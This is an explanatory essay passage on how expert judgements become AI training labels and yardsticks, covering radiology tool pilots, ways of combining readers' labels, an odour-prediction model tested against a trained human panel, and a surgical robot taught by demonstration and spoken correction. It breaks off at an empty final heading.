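| Tool | Labels the developers used | Reported result | Yardstick in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Average of three paediatric radiologists | 0.989 | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
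| Brain tumour outlines | Drawn by one of four experts, then revised and approved by a neuroradiologist | 0.79 to 0.91, depending on the region | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Chest X-ray triage | Diagnoses from four radiologists | 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
| Mammography | Biopsy results | 0.93 | Mostly one breast radiologist |
| Breast ultrasound | Biopsy results, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | 0.88 | Mostly one radiologist |

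### Reading a child's bone age

Doctors who treat growth disorders compare a child's age with the age of the child's skeleton, called bone age. To estimate bone age, a radiologist looks through an atlas of reference images for the closest match to an X-ray of the child's hand. Radiologists use several atlases in several ways, even within one hospital. They often disagree with one another, and the same radiologist may give the same X-ray a different age on another day. No later test shows who was right, so bone age is a soft judgement, even though radiologists state it in years and months.

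The developers averaged three radiologists' readings to produce each label. This removes some noise but hides how far apart the readings were and which atlas each radiologist used. The reported 0.989 measured agreement with the experts to within 12 months, which is a generous margin.

In the pilot, the tool often disagreed with the hospital's radiologists. One manager wondered whether the radiologists had learned a slightly different standard from the one used in the training data. Another realised that nobody had checked how consistent the hospital's own readings were: "I have no idea how good we are." If two atlases give ages eight months apart, a tool that has learned one perfectly will seem wrong by eight months to a radiologist who uses the other.

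### One radiologist as the yardstick

The mammography tool had better labels. Its developers used the results of biopsies, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample, from within 120 days of the mammogram. The hospital's pilot judged the tool against such results where it had them, but in most cases against one radiologist's opinion. One manager pointed out that it takes at least a year to find out whether a mammogram that looked clear really was.

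A single radiologist's reading is a poor measure of whether a woman has breast cancer. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covers about 258,000 Danish screening mammograms and compares the readings with biopsy results and two years of follow-up. The first radiologist to read each mammogram flagged 63.7% of the cancers and correctly cleared 97.8% of the women without cancer. Some of the missed cancers were probably not visible yet.

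Suppose a radiologist this good supplies the labels for 10,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer. The radiologist flags about 64 of those 100 and about 218 healthy women, 282 in total. A perfect tool would flag exactly the 100 women with cancer, so it would match only 64 of the radiologist's 282 positive labels and would seem to miss 77% of cancers.

The pilot therefore could not show whether the mammography tool was any good. One manager recalled "a lot of situations where the model was wrong" and a lot where the radiologist was wrong.

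The developers' own comparison had a different flaw. They reported that the tool's AUC was 0.11 higher than the radiologists', but a manager found that the readers had not looked at the patients' earlier mammograms. The developers had arranged this on purpose, to give people and software the same information. Radiologists routinely check earlier images, and failing to do so counts as malpractice, according to Lebovitz and colleagues. Lebovitz and colleagues also describe these readers as the source of the ground truth, although their summary of the tool lists biopsy results. The readers were probably the radiologists in the comparison. If so, the tool beat radiologists who were working without the earlier mammograms they would normally check.

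### Know-what and know-how

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointing pilots by distinguishing know-what from know-how. Know-what is the part of expertise that someone can record as an answer, such as "malignant" or "ten years and four months". Know-how is the practical skill of reaching an answer, which experts build through experience. A radiologist who is unsure may check earlier images, order another kind of scan, consider the patient's history or phone a colleague. A label records the radiologist's answer but none of these steps.

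Radiologists also judge one another by know-how. A radiologist sued over a wrong diagnosis can defend themselves by showing that they followed accepted practice. But developers report only how often a tool's answers match the labels.

Know-how overlaps with tacit knowledge, but much of what these tools lacked was not tacit. Any radiologist could state the rule about checking earlier mammograms. Managers also complained that the ultrasound tool worked from two cropped images and ignored important clinical information. Developers can add these missing inputs. For example, version 1.7.0 of Transpara, a commercial mammography tool, could not compare a mammogram with earlier ones, according to *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*. The American medical regulator, the FDA (2024), has since cleared a version that can. It would be harder to add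 a radiologist's sense of when an image is too ambiguous to rely on and which further test would help.

### Other reasons the pilots went badly

Missing know-how was only one of the problems. The brain tumour tool was trained on clean, research-quality scans, and the hospital's scans were messier. One of its outlines included half the scalp, an error that expert disagreement about the edge of a tumour doesn't explain.

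The managers also changed the label for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, to "normal" in the chest X-ray pilot, which changed how many patients would move up the queue. As with the map of Mars, the right label depended on what the tool was for. Lebovitz and colleagues describe the pilots through the managers' reactions and give no accuracy figures, so it is hard to tell how much each problem contributed.

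The hospital went on exploring the bone-age, brain tumour and chest X-ray tools, which had all learned from experts' opinions. It was undecided about the two breast tools, even though their developers had used biopsies, which make better labels. Radiologists had no good method for measuring brain tumours (one called the current method "horrible"), so a flawed tool might still be an improvement. The chest tool would only change the order in which radiologists read scans, and the managers could accept false alarms as long as it did not miss urgent cases. For breast cancer, the profession already had an accepted standard of proof, which the pilots did not meet.

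### Combining several readers

When no outcome is available, a developer can instead ask several experts. The simplest way to combine their answers is a majority vote, which gives every expert the same weight. A vote may need a rule for ties. When Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, tested its breast-density software against a panel of radiologists, the three most experienced members settled ties, according to a summary by Innolitics, a medical software firm.

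Another method is adjudication, where two readers answer first and another expert decides the cases where they disagree. A different adjudicator might have decided differently, so *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the adjudicator's label as one more opinion.

Neither method measures how good each reader is. The Dawid–Skene model, published by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene in 1979, estimates this from the readers' answers. The model assumes that each case has an unobserved true class, such as diseased or healthy. Each reader has an error table, which gives the probability of each answer for each true class. One reader might label 90% of diseased scans and 20% of healthy ones "diseased".

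Anyone who knew the error tables could calculate the probability that a case is diseased:

P(diseased | answers) = pD / (pD + (1 − p)H)

Here p is the share of all cases that are diseased. D is the probability that the readers would give these answers if the case were diseased, calculated by multiplying the relevant entries in their tables. H is the corresponding probability if the case were healthy.

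Conversely, anyone who knew the true classes could fill in the tables by counting. The developer knows neither, so the method alternates between them:

1. Start with a rough probability for each case, such as the share of readers who answered "diseased".
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and use them to estimate p and every reader's error table. A case with a probability of 70% counts as 0.7 of a diseased case and 0.3 of a healthy one.
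3. Use the new tables to recalculate the probability for each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the method has found that Anna is right 95% of the time, on diseased and healthy cases alike, while Ben and Carl are right 60% of the time. Anna says a scan is diseased, but Ben and Carl say it is healthy. If it is diseased, the probability of these answers is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If it is healthy, the probability is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. With even prior odds (p = 0.5), the probability of disease is 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018), or about 0.89. A majority vote would have labelled the scan healthy, but here Anna's answer outweighs the other two because she is much more accurate. The developer can also train on 0.89 as a soft label.

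The result depends heavily on the prior odds. If only one scan in 100 is diseased, the same three answers give a probability of about 0.08.

Multiplying the entries is valid only if the readers' mistakes are independent once the true class is fixed. If Ben wrongly calls a diseased scan healthy, that must not make Carl any more likely to do the same. Independence fails when readers learned the same bad habit, when the image is misleading, or when readers can see one another's answers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the Swedish region of Skåne, the second radiologist to read a mammogram normally sees the first one's assessment. Suppose three readers who are each 80% accurate all answer "diseased", again with even prior odds. The probability of disease is about 0.98 if they worked independently,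 but 0.80 if two of them copied the third.

The model also has no ground truth to check the readers against, so it estimates their accuracy from how much they agree with one another. If two of three readers share a misconception, it will rate them as more accurate than the one who is right. It also needs at least three readers unless the developer has other information about them, and none of the hospital's pilots had that many.

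### How disagreement can hide a weak model

Elangovan and colleagues worked out how uncertain labels affect a comparison between experts and a model. If three out of five radiologists choose the majority answer on a typical case, another radiologist of the same standard will match it about 60% of the time, and a coin toss will match it 50% of the time. Over 100 such cases, the radiologist has almost no chance of scoring at least 80%. If nine out of ten radiologists typically agree, the radiologist is almost certain to reach that score.

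They checked this on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had labelled each X-ray, and three others had read the same images. The table shows how often those three and an earlier Google model called Gemini 3 agreed with the majority of the five on whether the patient had a support device, such as a tube.

| How the five radiologists split | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
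| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% |

Gemini 3 seems nearly as good as a radiologist on the most disputed X-rays but is 26 points worse on the undisputed ones. A test of mainly disputed cases would have hidden this gap, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, especially when overall accuracy is below 80%. They also cite a 2025 dermatology study by Stutz and colleagues, which found that ignoring uncertainty made models look better than they were.

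Some of their other evidence is weaker. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 almost matched the radiologists overall and fell far behind them on the undisputed X-rays, but only about six of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart. They also reanalysed about 200,000 German mammograms, using answers drawn from the labels in place of another radiologist's, so those answers were bound to be right whenever the original doctors agreed.

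Uncertain labels can also make a good tool look bad. If a hospital's radiologists agree with one another only 60% of the time, a tool that is as good as any of them will score about 60% in a pilot, whatever accuracy its developers reported.

Sometimes an image doesn't contain enough information for a diagnosis. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) compared several sets of labels for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A program had extracted the original labels from written reports, and experts had later reviewed some of the images for other projects. The kappa scores showed moderate agreement at best between the original labels and three of the later sets. For pneumonia there was almost none, perhaps because doctors need more than an X-ray to diagnose it.

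Two of the researchers, who had no medical training, also labelled tubes in a second collection of X-rays. They agreed almost perfectly with the existing labels on tracheostomy tubes, which go into the windpipe through the neck. Anyone who has learned what to look for can see a tube on an X-ray.

### Labels from biopsies

A biopsy or a few years of follow-up can show who had breast cancer, so the labels do not have to rest on a radiologist's opinion. According to Lång and colleagues, the developers of Transpara 1.7.0 trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. Biopsy results provided the labels for more than 10,000 cancers. The developers also included earlier mammograms of some patients, marked to show where radiologists had missed a visible cancer.

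Labels like these contain information that the radiologists did not have when they read the mammograms. A tool can therefore learn to catch cancers that experts overlook, as American Express could improve on its loan officers by learning from repayments. The labels still depend on human judgement, since a pathologist interprets the biopsy and someone presumably has to mark where the cancer is. Little more is known about how the labels were made, because the details are proprietary, according to Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

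Swedish researchers tested this version of Transpara in a randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other, Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also highlighted suspicious areas on those with higher scores.

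Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the group with Transpara and 73.8% in the group without it. It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. Cancers found between screenings affected 1.55 women per 1,000 with Transpara and 1.76 without. This difference could easily be chance, but the results were enough to show that screening with Transpara was not substantially worse. Lång and colleagues found that Transpara also cut the number of readings by 44% among the first 80,000 women.

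The trial shows that a tool trained on biopsy results can do well in ordinary screening, which is more encouraging than the American hospital's experience. It does not show how much the labels contributed, because no group used a tool trained on radiologists' opinions. The trial also tested the software as an aid to radiologists, who still made the decisions, took symptoms such as lumps into account and discussed difficult cases with colleagues, so their know-how remained part of the process. Lebovitz and colleagues recommend a similar approach for fields where knowledge is uncertain, with human experts making the final decision.

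Outcome labels are incomplete too. Doctors biopsy only what looks suspicious, so "healthy" usually means that no cancer has been found yet. When ScreenPoint tested a later version of Transpara, most of the normal examinations had at least a year of normal follow-up, according to the FDA. The Swedish researchers counted cancers that appeared up to two years after screening.

A label of "cancer" also does not indicate how dangerous the cancer is. Lehnen and colleagues had the Transpara software and two radiologists independently read mammograms from 15,356 German women, and together they found 115 cancers. The software alone flagged ten of these, nine of which were invasive but of a relatively low-risk type. It missed 13 that radiologists caught, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. These numbers are small, and the software was not clearly worse than an average radiologist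 at finding the more dangerous cancers.

The Swedish results are more reassuring on this point. Between screenings, 43 women in the group screened with Transpara developed invasive cancers that were not the low-risk type, compared with 59 in the other group. However, the researchers designed the trial to compare the total number of cancers that appeared between screenings, and they reported the counts of 43 and 59 without a statistical test.

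## Putting smells into words: a trained panel and a map of odours

No test can show that a chemical smells of hay, whereas a biopsy can often settle whether a mammogram shows cancer. Smell also has no physical scale comparable to wavelength for colour or frequency for pitch. Airborne molecules bind to hundreds of types of receptor in the nose, and according to Move the Needle's *AI is giving computers a sense of smell* (2026), scientists have not agreed on a set of primary smells that would work like red, green and blue. Chemical structure is also an unreliable guide to smell. Carvone has two mirror-image forms, one smelling of spearmint and the other of caraway, as *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) points out.

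Describing a smell is therefore a soft judgement, and a model that predicts smells has to learn from what people report. *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Olfactory Perception* (Lee, Mayhew and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model, built at Google. The researchers trained it on descriptions from trade catalogues and tested it against a panel of people they had taught to describe smells.

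### From catalogue entries to a map

The training data consisted of judgements that people had already recorded. Two flavour and fragrance databases, GoodScents and Leffingwell, describe chemicals with words such as "creamy" and "grassy". Combined, they supplied about 5,000 molecules and 138 labels, each marked as present or absent for each molecule. If an entry lacks the word "nutty", training treats that as a "no", even if the person who wrote the entry just didn't think of the word.

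The model is a graph neural network, which represents a molecule as points (atoms) joined by lines (bonds). It starts with numbers describing each atom, such as its element and how many hydrogens are attached, and each bond, such as whether it is part of a ring. In each round of processing, the network updates every atom's numbers using those of the atoms next to it, so after several rounds they reflect a wider neighbourhood. It then condenses the whole molecule into 256 numbers and uses these to give a probability for each of the 138 labels. Training uses a weighted version of the logarithmic error measure.

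The 256 numbers are coordinates on the "map" of the title. Molecules with similar smells should end up close together on it, even when their structures differ. Jasmine and lavender molecules fall within a larger floral region, but this arrangement disappears when the coordinates come from a standard chemical fingerprint.

The facts that Lee and colleagues list for atoms and bonds are the same for a molecule and its mirror image, so the network would presumably give both forms of carvone the same description.

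The model's average AUC was 0.89 on catalogue molecules held back during training. This is weak evidence of how well it would do on new chemicals, because the test molecules and their odour labels came from the same catalogues as the training data, and the researchers had used these scores to choose between versions of the model.

### Training the panel

For the real test, Lee and colleagues needed descriptions of molecules that were not in the catalogues. They recruited people and taught them 55 odour words, each with a picture and a reference smell, so that everyone would use the word to mean the same thing.

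Candidates then took an entry test on 20 common odours. They had to choose reasonable words, and when they smelled the same thing again, their new ratings had to match the first with a correlation above 0.35. This is a low bar, because a person could pass while giving quite different scores the second time.

At least 15 panellists rated each of 400 new molecules twice, scoring every word on the list that applied. The researchers had diluted the samples to make them about equally strong. They had also chosen molecules that differed in structure or smell from one another and from anything in the training data.

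The panel's average ratings in the first and second rounds correlated at 0.80, and were more consistent than those in an earlier public dataset. The reference smells may explain this consistency, but the entry test may also have contributed by excluding the least consistent people.

### Fifty-three per cent

Lee and colleagues treated the panel's average as the ground truth. For each molecule, they measured how well the model's scores and each panellist's scores for the 55 words correlated with that average. For 53% of molecules, the model's scores correlated better with the average than the median panellist's did. A random forest, an older type of model, did so for 41% when trained on the same catalogues.

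The comparison covers 323 molecules, because the researchers dropped 77 of the original 400, mostly for being too faint or contaminated. So the model beat the median panellist on about 171 molecules, roughly ten more than half. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in six. Lee and colleagues describe the model as "roughly on par" with the median panellist. That fits the numbers better than the headline on Monell Center's *A Step Closer to Digitizing the Sense of Smell*, which says the model describes odours "better than human panelists". The evidence that the model beats the random forest is much stronger.

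Although the model was on par with a panellist, the two were doing different tasks. Panellists reported what they smelled rather than trying to predict the panel's average, so anyone who perceived odours unusually scored badly for reporting them accurately. Like Goldberg's linear models of clinicians, the model is consistent from day to day and has learned a kind of consensus. But the panellists could smell the sample, while the model had only the structure of the molecule that the sample was supposed to contain.

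The samples often contained other chemicals besides the named molecule. The researchers separated 50 samples into their components and had people sniff each component. In 15 samples, the smell came from contaminants rather than the named molecule. For instance, the panel called one chemical buttery because the bottle contained traces of diacetyl, which smells of butter. The panel described the sample correctly, but "buttery" would have been the wrong label for the molecule. In another sample, the panel and the model both detected pine, which turned out to come from a contaminant, so the model was getting credit for predicting a smell that the molecule does not have. The 50 samples included many suspicious ones. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 31.5% of all their samples had significant contamination, and they removed the 32 molecules with known or suspected problems before scoring the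 model.

Results also varied by word. The model did best on smells with a simple chemical cause, such as garlic (sulphur) and fish (compounds called amines). It did worst on musk, which at least five unrelated families of molecules can produce. Musk was the only word on which the model fell outside the range of the human raters. The panellists had trouble with musk too, in their case because they seldom have occasion to name it. They agreed much less about such smells than about common food smells like "nutty" and "cheesy".

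### Why fifteen noses are better than one

The average of several people's ratings can be stable even when their individual ratings are not. If each rating is the sum of a part that all raters share and the rater's own error, reliability is the proportion of the variation in ratings that comes from the shared part. It is also the expected correlation between two raters who score the same samples.

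If one rater's reliability is 0.30, the shared part accounts for 0.30 of the variation and error for 0.70. Averaging 15 raters leaves the shared part as it was, but their errors partly cancel, and the variation due to error shrinks to 0.70 / 15, or about 0.047. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.047), or about 0.87. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result for any number of raters k and any single-rater reliability r:

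R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula can also be used to calculate how reliable each rater needs to be. For 15 raters to reach 0.80, the figure Lee and colleagues report for their panel, each rater needs a reliability of only about 0.21.

| Raters averaged | Reliability if one rater has 0.30 | Reliability if one rater has 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
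| 30 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

This helps explain why a model could match a panellist. One person's description of an unfamiliar chemical is a poor guide to the next person's. Matching the panel as a whole would be far harder. As with the radiologists' labels, any inconsistency left in the panel's average also limits how well a model can score.

Like the Dawid–Skene model, the formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. Sharing reference smells makes this assumption less likely to hold, because a bad reference smell for hay would mislead the whole panel in the same way.

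### What the average erases

The Spearman–Brown formula treats all differences between panellists' ratings as error, but some of these differences are permanent. People carry different versions of the genes for smell receptors, and Lee and colleagues cite research showing that this affects how they perceive odours. Suppose five of 15 panellists find a molecule powerfully musky and score it 90 out of 100, while the other ten cannot smell the musk and score it 0. The average is 30, the same as if all 15 had found the molecule faintly musky and scored it 30.

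A larger panel would only estimate that misleading 30 more precisely. Keeping the individual scores would help, as a soft label does for yes-or-no answers. Lee and colleagues say they designed their model to predict the population average and that it does not account for individual differences.

The panel's 0.80 does not show the problem either, because the same people rated the molecules both times. Someone who cannot smell musk failed to smell it twice, which looks like consistency. For the same reason, the 0.21 in the table is probably too high as a measure of how far two different people agree. A different 15 people might have produced a different average. Osmo, a company set up to commercialise the research, describes the panellists as ethnically diverse, but 15 people can represent only a little of the genetic variation in the population.

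### What a list of 55 words leaves out

A fixed list makes people's answers comparable. If panellists could write whatever they liked, somebody would have to decide whether one person's "old books" was another's "musty". But when a quality has no word on the list, panellists have to leave it out or record it under the nearest word. Two molecules with the same 55 scores are identical in the data, even if anyone could tell them apart by smell.

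One of the paper's experiments gives some idea of how serious this is. Lee and colleagues put together 41 sets of three molecules, in which the word descriptions suggested that the two with the more similar structures did not have the more similar smells. Panellists then rated how alike the smells were, without using the list. Their ratings agreed with the descriptions in 90% of the sets, so the words do capture large differences. Fine differences are another matter, since the researchers chose these sets because the descriptions differed. (The model got half of the sets right, no better than guessing. The random forest got 19%, because it relied more on structural similarity, which was misleading in every set.)

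The choice of language may also matter. Many of the English words on the panel's list name a source, such as "garlic", "hay" and "fishy". Makri and colleagues cite research showing that some languages have more abstract words for smells and let their speakers name odours more efficiently. They asked language models some of their questions about smell in 21 languages and found that combining the answers improved the predictions. Each language may contribute distinctions that the others lack, but combining 21 noisy answers would help even if the vocabularies were equivalent, just as averaging 15 panellists does.

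The map also leaves out concentration and mixtures because of how the researchers presented the samples. They diluted each one to a standard strength, although *GraphNOSE* (2026) notes that some molecules smell different at higher concentrations. The panel was also meant to smell one chemical at a time, whereas the smell of a rose or a cup of coffee comes from a mixture. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their map gives no clear guidance on what a mixture will smell like.

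### Where odour prediction stands

Later researchers have worked on several of these gaps. POMMIX extends the map to mixtures, and Makri and colleagues report a correlation of 0.779 between its predictions of how similar two mixtures smell and people's ratings. *Molecular Odor Prediction Based on Multi-Feature Graph Attention Networks* (2025) addresses the shortage of examples for rare odour words and reports better predictions than earlier models. *GraphNOSE* (September 2026) still calls predicting smell from structure an open problem.

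General-purpose language models learn something about smell from text, but less than one might expect. The best of the 21 model set-ups that Makri and colleagues tested answered 64.4% of 1,010 questions correctly, and more than half of the questions had only two possible answers. The models scored about seven percentage points higher on average when given a chemical's name than when given its structure in code, which suggests they were mostly recalling what people had written about familiar substances. The tests date from April 2026, and newer models may well do better.

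The boldest claims come from Osmo. Three of the 2023 paper's authors, including Osmo's chief executive, Alex Wiltschko, joined the company while the paper was under review and own part of it. In November 2026, Wiltschko said that Osmo's latest model had reached human-level "olfactory intelligence". According to Le Fil IA's *Une start-up de l'olfaction affirme que son nez artificiel à base d'IA* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, this means the model detects and distinguishes smells as well as an average person and creates them about as well as a junior perfumer. About 70 trained raters have helped supply more than 10 million labels. The 2023 panel produced about 660,000 scores, counting each word separately for every person, molecule and round.

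Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) also reports that not everyone is convinced. Gilbert, in *Smoke, Mirrors, and AI*, calls the link between molecular properties and odour words "hardly breaking news". This is fair in that the random forest also found such a link, but the newer model used it better. Gilbert's other complaint, about Osmo's self-promotion, is harder to dismiss. Makri and colleagues overstate the 2023 result by crediting that model with human-level descriptions of 500,000 molecules, when the panel smelled only 400. The rest are predictions, mostly for molecules that nobody has ever made.

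Those predictions can be useful even if they aren't as good as a panel's descriptions. Lee and colleagues estimate that their panel would need about 70 person-years of continuous smelling to describe all 500,000 molecules. A company can use a model to pick a few hundred promising molecules and have people smell those. Osmo does something similar when it looks for new ingredients, and according to Fortune (2025), it also predicts whether each candidate will be safe and affordable.

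## Skilled movement: teaching a surgical robot by demonstration and spoken correction

People can teach a movement by demonstrating it. Surgeons in the United States remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year. During the operation, they clip two narrow tubes, one carrying bile and the other blood, and cut each tube between its clips. A surgeon can list these steps but cannot fully describe how the hands carry them out. Collins calls this somatic tacit knowledge.

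*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that clips and cuts the tubes of pig gallbladders outside the body. It controls a da Vinci, a surgical robot whose arms a surgeon normally moves from a console. The system had to learn from people's movements how hard to pull on the gallbladder and exactly where to place a clip. These are softer judgements than whether a clip has closed a tube, which anyone can check.

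### Eighteen thousand short demonstrations

In *ImitateCholec*, Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) published the recordings used for SRT-H. They divided the clipping and cutting into 17 tasks. One instrument grasps the neck of the gallbladder and pulls it to expose the tubes. The other puts three clips on the left tube and cuts it, then does the same on the right, returning to a starting position after each clip and cut.

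The demonstrators sat at the console, watched the tissue in 3D through a headset and moved the instruments with hand controls. Thirty times a second, the system saved the positions of the arms and images from the main camera and two small cameras on the instruments. Each demonstration covered one task and lasted about four seconds on average.

| | Normal demonstrations | Recoveries from a bad position |
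|---|---|---|
| First demonstrator (31 gallbladders) | 12,303 | 4,892 |
| Second demonstrator (3 gallbladders) | 885 | 263 |
| Total | 13,188 | 5,155 |
| Recording time | 14.7 hours | 6.8 hours |

The team may not have trained the robot on all of this data. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, reports about 17 hours and 16,000 demonstrations.

According to Hansen and colleagues, both demonstrators were research assistants with no clinical role, and a surgical resident had trained them. The robot therefore learned the resident's technique secondhand. However, Axel Krieger, one of the system's developers, spoke of learning from "expert surgeons" in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025).

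A real cut can be made only once, so the demonstrators mostly rehearsed. They used clips that did not lock and put the scissors around a tube without closing them. They clipped and cut for real only on the last repetition for each tube. The researchers later added a computed closing movement to the rehearsed cuts, which make up most of the cutting demonstrations.

### Copying one movement at a time

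The simplest way to learn from such recordings is behaviour cloning. It produces a policy, a model that takes in the robot's sensor readings and returns the next movement.

1. Record what the demonstrator saw at each moment and what they did next.
2. Treat the images as the input and the movement as the label.
3. Train the policy to reduce the gap between its predicted movement and the label. If the demonstrator moved the clip applier 2 mm to the left and the policy predicts 1.5 mm, the gap is 0.5 mm.
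4. Let the policy control the robot. It receives an image, makes a movement, receives a new image and continues.

The first three steps are much like training a radiology tool on scans and diagnoses. The fourth is different because the policy's movements affect the images it receives next, whereas a wrong diagnosis does not change the next patient's X-ray. If a clip applier drifts 2 mm off course, the resulting image may not resemble anything in the recordings, which makes the next movement more likely to be wrong too.

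### Why small errors compound

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a limit on how much worse than the demonstrator a learned policy can perform. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), and the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator in a share ε of the situations the demonstrator encountered. The policy's total penalty can then exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε.

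With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 100² × 0.001 = 10, or the equivalent of ten completely wasted steps. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises it to 40.

To see where the square comes from, suppose the policy makes all its errors on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps then means a 10% chance of an error on that step. A policy that never recovers loses all 100 steps, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the errors are spread evenly over the task, some come late and spoil only a few steps, so the expected loss is about 4.9.

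The bound on excess cost is much lower if mistakes are easy to correct and the policy is accurate in the situations its own actions lead to. Let ε now be the error rate in those situations, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The excess cost is then at most uTε.

| Situation | Limit on the excess cost | With T = 100 and ε = 0.001 |
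|---|---|---|
| Accurate only in the demonstrator's situations | T²ε | 10 |
| Accurate in its own situations; a mistake costs 1 step | uTε, u = 1 | 0.1 |
| The same; a mistake costs 5 steps | uTε, u = 5 | 0.5 |
| The same; a mistake ruins the whole task | uTε, u = 100 | 10 |

A robot that fails to grasp the gallbladder can try again, so u is small. But if it cuts the wrong tube, no later movement can undo the damage, and the advantage disappears.

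### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to make a policy accurate in its own situations:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of them.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat.

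At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best on a separate test. Ross and colleagues tried the method on a racing game, with a person as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. It beat earlier methods on both.

The 0.1 in the table omits a constant that is part of the full guarantee for DAgger. This constant does not grow with the length of the task, but it could easily be larger than 0.1. The policy also has to stay accurate over a wider range of situations than the demonstrations covered, which may be harder than copying the demonstrations.

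DAgger also requires someone to run a partly trained policy on tissue. The surgical expert then has to specify the right movement for an image without making the movement, which may be very hard for someone who learned the skill with their hands.

### Staged failures and corrections in words

SRT-H's developers dealt with this partly by staging failures. The demonstrators deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned an instrument, then recorded how to recover. These recoveries make up 28% of the published demonstrations. Krieger described the work to Science Friday as trying to predict the robot's small mistakes: "You anticipate mistakes. How could I fail?" Staging failures takes less work than DAgger and is safer, but it is less reliable because the data covers only the failures people thought of, and the robot may fail in other ways.

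The developers also split the system into two models that communicate in words. The upper model decides what to do. Every three seconds it processes the five latest images from the main camera and produces three outputs:

- the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube;
- a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself;
- a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me".

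The flag determines which of the two instructions the lower model receives. The model turns that instruction and the images from all the cameras into about two seconds of movement. In training, the developers set the flag to "no" for normal demonstrations and "yes" for recoveries, so the lower model learned to match each kind of instruction with the right kind of movement.

Using words makes DAgger more practical because someone watching the robot can say "move the right gripper away from me" at once, but could hardly dictate the angles of six joints. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) lists "online language fine-tuning" of the upper model as part of the system and labels it "HL Dagger", for "high-level". Presumably the team collected spoken or written corrections while the robot was working and trained the upper model on them. People can also direct the robot with words during an operation,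 since it responds to spoken commands such as "grab the gallbladder head", according to The Robot Report.

Words are also a coarse way to describe a movement. The system has only 18 kinds of correction, and "closer to me" doesn't specify how far or how fast to move. The lower model has to learn those details from the recovery demonstrations.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the upper model's outputs matched the labels 97% of the time for the next task and 95% for whether a correction was needed, but only 70% for which correction to make. The last figure is less worrying than it looks, because picking at random from the 18 corrections would match about 6% of the time, and the model can replace a poor choice three seconds later. When a gripper is both too low and too far left, two different corrections might also be equally good, though only one matches the label.

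### Eight unseen gallbladders

The team then tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that were not in the training data. It completed all 17 tasks on every one, without anyone taking over. It corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, according to ZME Science, or roughly 48 times over 136 tasks. In one case the clip applier was about to close on both tubes, and a corrective instruction moved it onto one. Many of these slips could have ended the attempt if the robot had not recovered.

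Eight successes in eight attempts are encouraging, but the robot's true success rate could still be well below 100%. A robot that succeeds 69% of the time would get eight out of eight about one time in 20.

The phrase "without human intervention" also needs some qualification. The robot performed only the middle part of the operation, and it stopped for people to load clips and change instruments, tasks a surgical nurse would normally do. The tissue did not bleed or move with breathing, although the robot coped with red dye that imitated blood.

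The robot moved less than the one surgeon it was compared with, and more smoothly, but took nearly 41% longer. Krieger told Science Friday that the team ran it slowly so that someone could step in, and that the comparison was not thorough. Smoothness is easy to measure, but it is an odd way to score surgery because it barely reflects whether the surgeon made good decisions.

Kim and colleagues also tested versions without corrective instructions, without the instrument cameras, without the online fine-tuning and without the split into two models. They concluded that this two-level design made the robot better at recovering from bad positions. They did not compare demonstrations by surgeons with demonstrations by research assistants, so the effect of the demonstrators' expertise remains unknown.

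### What the recordings leave out

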